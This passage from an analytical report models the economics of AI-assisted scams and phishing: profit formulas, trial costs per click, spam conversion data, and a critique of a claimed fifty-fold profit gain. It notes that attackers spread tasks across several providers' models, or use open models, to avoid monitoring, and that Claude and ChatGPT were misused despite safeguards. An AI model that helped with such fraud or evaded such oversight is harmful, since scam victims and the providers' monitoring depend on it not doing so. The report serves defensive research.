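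Each company sees only its own part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use different models at different stages. The dating-app operator used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers and a third to make pictures. EvilTokens, as Devendorf describes it, sends text to OpenAI for translation but summarises stolen mail with Llama, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI might see some of the emails sent for translation, but not the search for payments. Mishcon de Reya adds that skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched.

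Company records also rarely show what would have happened without the model. Romance scams and fake investment schemes are much older than ChatGPT, and the Cambodian network had staff who could have written messages themselves. Proof that a scammer used a model for translation doesn't show whether it brought in new victims or only saved the cost of a translator. The dating apps are a clearer case of added capacity, since 170,000 messages a day would have required hundreds of people typing full time. Posts on criminal forums could reveal more about why scammers use or avoid these tools, but some of those posts are sales pitches or boasts.

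Commercial interests affect the reports in different ways. Huntress and Abnormal sell protection against the attacks they describe, and both gain if customers see AI as a new danger that older products can't handle. AI companies benefit from showing that they catch criminals and from finding that their models have not given those criminals radically new abilities. They have less reason to publicise misuse they missed, although Anthropic admits that its safeguards failed in several cases.

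Abnormal's analyst concluded that EvilTokens used AI for something other than writing every lure. This conclusion deserves somewhat more trust because it runs against the company's interest. Abnormal has promoted software that identifies machine-written email, and a service that used AI to write every lure would have been a good advertisement for it.

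## What language models do to the cost of a scam

Company reports show that scammers use language models, but they seldom show how much money the models save or earn them. There is little direct evidence of these amounts because scammers don't publish their finances. A simple profit formula can still show which costs a model reduces and in which scams the saving matters.

### A formula for profit

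profit = N × (d × k × q × v − c) − F

N is the number of messages, d is the share that reach an inbox, k is the click rate among those, q is the share of clicks that lead to a payment, and v is the amount the scammer gets from each payment. Writing and sending one message costs c, and F is the total of fixed costs such as software.

A language model can reduce the cost of each message by writing faster, or increase the delivery and click rates by writing better. A scammer's income per message is the delivery rate times the click rate, the payment rate and the amount each victim pays, so doubling the click rate doubles income if the rest stay the same. But a scammer with no way to collect the money has a payment rate of zero and earns nothing, however many people click.

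### The cost of a personal email

In the trial at TU Braunschweig, an expert spent seven minutes on each personalised email, which comes to $2.33 at an assumed wage of $20 an hour. Czybik and colleagues estimate that their models produced 4,010 emails for about $120, or 3 cents each. That estimate is made up of $100 to rent a graphics processor for 50 hours and $20 spent on web searches.

| | Personalised by hand | Personalised by model |
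|---|---|---|
| Cost per email | $2.33 | $0.03 |
| Emails sent | 100 | 3,310 |
| Total cost | $233 | $99 |
| Clicks | 24 | 330 |
| Cost per click | $9.72 | $0.30 |

People clicked on the expert's emails more than twice as often, but each click cost about 32 times as much. The figures leave out sending costs and the time it took to build the system.

The comparison depends heavily on the wage. Heiding and colleagues use $2.25 an hour as a global average. At that wage, the expert's emails cost 26 cents each and $1.09 per click, less than four times the model's cost. A scam compound that holds its workers by force may pay even less.

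The saving also depends on sending the emails unchecked. In the 101-person trial by Heiding and colleagues, checking an email took about a minute even when it needed no changes. At $20 an hour, that minute costs 33 cents, eleven times as much as generating the email, and would raise the model's cost per click to about $3.60.

Cost per click matters most when a scammer has more targets than they have time to reach. If only 100 people at a company were worth deceiving, the model would get about 10 clicks for $3 at the trial's rates, and the expert would get 24 for $233. The expert's 14 extra clicks would cost about $16 each, which could easily be worthwhile in BEC, where the average reported loss is about $123,000. Even if only one click in a thousand led to a loss of that size, each click would be worth $123 on average. For the most valuable targets, a more persuasive model would therefore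 matter much more than a cheaper one.

Most phishing isn't personalised, and writing a generic email costs almost nothing per recipient. Among comparable people at TU Braunschweig, the model's personalised emails got 3.6 more clicks per 100 delivered than its generic one, so each extra click cost roughly 85 cents. That figure is uncertain because the difference in clicks was only borderline significant.

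### Why mass spam saves little

Josten and Weis paid $2.45 to have GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 1,443 spam emails, or 0.17 cents each. They call this highly cost-effective, partly because spammers typically send each email to thousands of addresses. Mailing at that scale had already made human writing almost free per recipient. If someone spends an hour on a template at $20 an hour and sends it to a million people, the writing costs 0.002 cents per recipient.

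Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured what one such campaign earned. They infiltrated the Storm botnet and changed the links in some of its spam so that they led to harmless copies of the advertised sites. Over 26 days, they followed pharmacy spam from the mailing list to the checkout page:

| Stage | Number | Share of addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses on the mailing lists | 347,590,389 | 100% |
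| Emails accepted by a mail server | About 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, or just under $8 per million emails. Paying someone else to send the emails would have cost nearly $80 per million, or more than $25,000 in total. Kanich and colleagues suggest that the campaign was profitable only because Storm's operators were advertising their own pharmacy business. If so, their main cost would have been the wages of two or three good programmers.

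Writing the emails cost little compared with what the campaign earned. Even if each of its ten body texts took an hour to write at $20 an hour, the total was $200. Kanich and colleagues observed about 1.5% of the botnet and estimate that the whole campaign brought in around $7,000 a day. A model that wrote all ten texts for free would have saved less than 3% of one day's revenue.

Rewording every email separately would cost $1,700 per million at the price Josten and Weis paid, more than 200 times what Storm's pharmacy spam earned per million. At a hundredth of that price, it would cost $17, still about twice the revenue. A bulk sender with similar earnings would do better to reword the template occasionally. Phishing for passwords may earn more per message, which could make separate versions profitable.

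Better delivery could be worth much more to a bulk sender than cheaper writing. Only 0.007% of the pharmacy emails sent to test accounts at Gmail reached the inbox, and none did at Hotmail. If rewording doubled Gmail's share, it would double the income from Gmail recipients. But mail servers never accepted about three-quarters of the emails, for reasons such as blocklists and invalid addresses, which rewording doesn't affect. Kanich and colleagues strongly caution against applying their rates to other campaigns, so these figures are a guide to proportions, not to what spam earns today.

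Screening spam with a language model can cost more than writing it. Heiding and colleagues estimate that screening 1,000 emails with a leading model in 2025 cost between $3.36 and $8.94. Microsoft handles 5.2 billion emails a day, which would cost over $17 million to screen at the lower price. The spammer pays for a rewrite once and sends it to thousands of people, while the provider pays to screen every copy. Cheap checks on senders and links therefore remain important even if models are better at judging the text.

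### Testing the fifty-fold claim

Heiding and colleagues claim that AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. Earlier economic work had suggested that phishing hardly paid. They cite a simulation by Konradt, Schilling and Werners (2016), in *Phishing*, which they summarise as suggesting that only people who are very willing to take risks would do it. Their own model uses the click rates from the 101-person trial and makes these assumptions:

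- Each payment brings the phisher $136, an industry estimate.
- Between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a payment, with a middle estimate of 2.35%. Heiding and colleagues found no credible figures for phishing, so they borrowed these from legitimate marketing.
- A fully automated email takes one minute of the phisher's time and costs 5 cents, of which 4 cents pay for the language model and 1 cent for domains. An expert's email takes 30 minutes and costs 1 cent.
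- Time spent phishing has a price, because the phisher could have earned a wage elsewhere. This is $34.55 an hour in the United States and $2.25 on average worldwide.

The table gives their hourly profits at the global wage, with the profit per email worked out from the same assumptions.

| Payment rate | Expert, per hour | Automated, per hour | Expert, per email | Automated, per email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
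| 0.6% | −$1.40 | $21.10 | −$0.69 | $0.35 |
| 2.35% | $1.20 | $98.00 | $0.60 | $1.63 |
| 7.9% | $9.40 | $341.90 | $4.69 | $5.69 |

Heiding and colleagues don't show how they arrived at 50. Where both methods make money, the automated one earns about 80 times as much per hour at the middle payment rate and 36 times as much at the highest. Per email, it earns only 2.7 and 1.2 times as much. The hourly gap is wider because the automated phisher emails 60 people an hour and the expert emails two. To earn the higher profit, the phisher needs 30 times as many targets, all as likely to click as the university volunteers were. At 60 an hour, the phisher would email all 5,000 employees of a company in about two working weeks.

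The hourly profit also depends heavily on the assumption that each automated email takes a minute. If each took 30 seconds, the profit would double. Heiding and colleagues write elsewhere that full automation removes all manual work, in which case profit per hour of work has no upper limit and is not a useful measure.

The figure of 30 minutes per expert email is harder to justify. The researchers took roughly that long to study one person and write an individual email, but the experts in the trial sent their whole group the same invitation, and the 54% click rate comes from that shared email. If the experts spent 30 minutes on it and sent it to 24 people, they spent 75 seconds per person. At the middle payment rate, an expert would then earn about $80 an hour, and the automated emails' advantage would shrink from about 80-fold to 1.2-fold. A larger and more varied audience would need several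 emails, but each could still go to many people.

The automated method also has a fixed cost. Heiding and colleagues estimate that building their tool took 260 hours of skilled work, worth $16,120. The first three rows below use their click rate, and the rest use the rate from TU Braunschweig.

| Click rate | Payment rate | Profit per automated email | Emails needed to recover $16,120 |
|---|---|---|---|
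| 54% | 7.9% | $5.69 | 2,832 |
| 54% | 2.35% | $1.63 | 9,878 |
| 54% | 0.6% | $0.35 | 45,860 |
| 10.4% | 7.9% | $1.03 | About 15,700 |
| 10.4% | 2.35% | $0.24 | About 66,000 |
| 10.4% | 0.6% | Slight loss | Never |

The tool must more than break even to earn more in total than an expert. At the global wage, automation saves only about $1 per email, so by these figures the tool would overtake the expert after roughly 16,000 emails. Heiding and colleagues estimate around 5,000, which is hard to reconcile with their own figures for hourly profit.

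Payment rates could be well outside the assumed range. In the Storm experiment, 0.27% of visitors to the pharmacy site tried to buy something, less than half of the lowest assumption. At that rate, the tool would need about 150,000 recipients to pay for itself, even with a 54% click rate. Below about 0.12%, it would lose money at any scale. But about 8% of visitors to Storm's fake postcard sites ran the program offered there, and between 5% and 44% of those who clicked in the trial by Bethany and colleagues entered data. Scammers still have to turn an infected computer or a stolen password into money, so these higher rates are upper limits on the payment rate.

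Automation probably makes personalised phishing more profitable, since it reduces the largest cost of writing to people individually. The fifty-fold figure overstates what is known about the gain, because it compares hourly profits, assumes an unlimited supply of good targets and includes work the experts didn't do in their costs. Heiding and colleagues add that large profits may not last once people adapt their defences.

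### The cost of following up

Their model also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, which they acknowledge probably overstates the profit from phishing. In scams that depend on conversation, that time can be most of the work. Suppose each click leads to half an hour of messages. At the highest payment rate and the global wage, the automated phisher's profit falls from $342 to about $18 an hour, and the expert's from $9.40 to $5.30. Automating the first email then makes the work 3.4 times as profitable per hour, instead of 36 times.

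Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argues that some scam emails are so implausible because following up on replies takes work. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence. If someone corresponds for a week and then becomes suspicious, the scammer has wasted a week's work. An absurd story discourages sceptical people from replying, so those who do reply are more likely to pay.

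In Herley's model, a scammer gains G from each person who pays and loses C on each conversation with someone who doesn't. Answering everyone is profitable only if the share of respondents who will pay is greater than C / (G + C). If one respondent in 100 will pay, G has to be more than 99 times C.

Two hypothetical scam emails go to the same number of people. Each victim who pays brings in $1,000, and the scammer answers every reply. The table compares the results when a person handles the replies for $20 each and when a language model handles them for 50 cents each.

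| Email | Replies | Payers | Profit with a person answering | Profit with a model answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | 2,000 | 30 | −$10,000 | $29,000 |
| Crude | 200 | 20 | $16,000 | $19,900 |

A crude email leads to fewer wasted conversations, so it is the better choice when a person answers the replies. A model makes those conversations so cheap that a polished email earns more. This inference goes beyond Herley's argument, which predates modern language models, but it suggests that models could save some scammers far more on replies than on the first message. The dating-app operator who used Claude relied on this kind of saving.

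The evidence for Herley's explanation is thin. In one online collection of scam emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% mentioned other West African countries. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. Crude emails might come mostly from beginners who lack the means for anything better and rarely find a victim, while a small number of more convincing emails bring in most of the money.

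If scammers write crude emails deliberately, as Herley argues, a model that only improves the prose is no use to them. If they write crudely because they have to, they should adopt it quickly. Hao and colleagues found that the spam they attributed to models was more formal and had fewer errors, which fits the second explanation better. But their data include spam that doesn't lead to a long correspondence, and Herley's reason for writing crudely wouldn't apply to that spam.

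### Costs that wording doesn't change

Many of a scammer's costs have nothing to do with language. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) lists what it takes to make money from spam advertising, including domain names, web hosting, a way to accept payments and a way to deliver the goods. Fraud without a product to deliver needs a way to move stolen money. Van Wegberg, Klievink and van Eeten (2017) describe how criminals who use malware to steal from online accounts specialise in separate tasks, which a successful scheme has to combine. Some sell access to infected computers, some provide the malware, and others recruit money mules, people who pass stolen money through their own accounts.

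Herley points out that criminals who steal millions of passwords still need to recruit and manage money mules to empty the accounts. If the bank reverses the transfer, the scammer earns nothing for the work.

Suppose a fraud group spends $100 a week on writing, $300 on domains and hijacked accounts, and $600 on laundering. If a language model did the writing for free, the group's weekly costs would fall by 10%, from $1,000 to $900. Better writing could bring in more victims, but if the group's money mules can handle only 20 transfers a week, a twenty-first victim would add nothing to its income, so the group would gain more from another mule than from a better email.

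Models can reduce some of these other costs. The Russian espionage group had Claude set up domains and mail servers, and EvilTokens uses a model to find payments in stolen mailboxes. Neither saving comes from rewording emails, so a filter that recognised every rewritten message would not remove either one.

### What beginners gain

Trials that compare models with people are poor evidence of how much models help beginners, because experienced people wrote most of the human versions. Heiding and colleagues, for example, timed themselves researching and writing emails manually because they wanted to imitate experienced phishers, not novices. The trials show how much time an expert could save, which may be very different from how much more a beginner could achieve.

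Researchers could measure this by giving beginners the same story and targets, letting a random half of them use a language model, and sending the resulting emails to consenting participants. A second experiment would have to cover the technical work, because someone who can write a convincing email may still be unable to get it delivered or build a login page.

Language probably holds some scammers back. Herley notes that the Nigerian scam takes skill in manipulation, a lot of invention and command of a language that isn't native to most Nigerians. A scammer can copy the first email from someone else but has to improvise the replies. A model that translates and suggests answers could therefore help most with long conversations. The scam networks that OpenAI investigated used ChatGPT for this.

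Poor writing is less of an obstacle to generic phishing because beginners can copy a real bank notice or an old scam. At TU Braunschweig, a password-reset email adapted from an old template did about as well as GPT-4o's generic email.

Automating personalisation still takes technical skill. Heiding and colleagues estimate that someone with intermediate programming skills could build a tool like theirs in about 260 hours, but stress that downloading a model and giving it instructions is not enough. Their estimate is based on 2024 models, and current ones can do much more of the programming. Only one person has to build the tool. If a seller split the $16,120 cost among 100 buyers, each would pay about $161, far less than the price of the EvilTokens kit.

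Even then, a beginner may gain less from better writing than an experienced scammer would. Take two invented scammers who each send 10,000 emails and receive $136 per payment:

| | Beginner | Experienced scammer |
|---|---|---|
| Emails that reach an inbox | 20% | 80% |
| Clicks that lead to a payment | 0.1% | 2% |
| Expected income at a 1% click rate | $2.72 | $218 |
| Expected income at a 4% click rate | $10.88 | $870 |

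Quadrupling the click rate earns the beginner an extra $8 and the experienced scammer an extra $650. An experienced scammer probably writes better already and would improve less, but even a 10% increase in the click rate would add about $22. If a beginner buys a kit that handles delivery and account theft, their figures move closer to those in the right-hand column, and fluent writing earns them much more.
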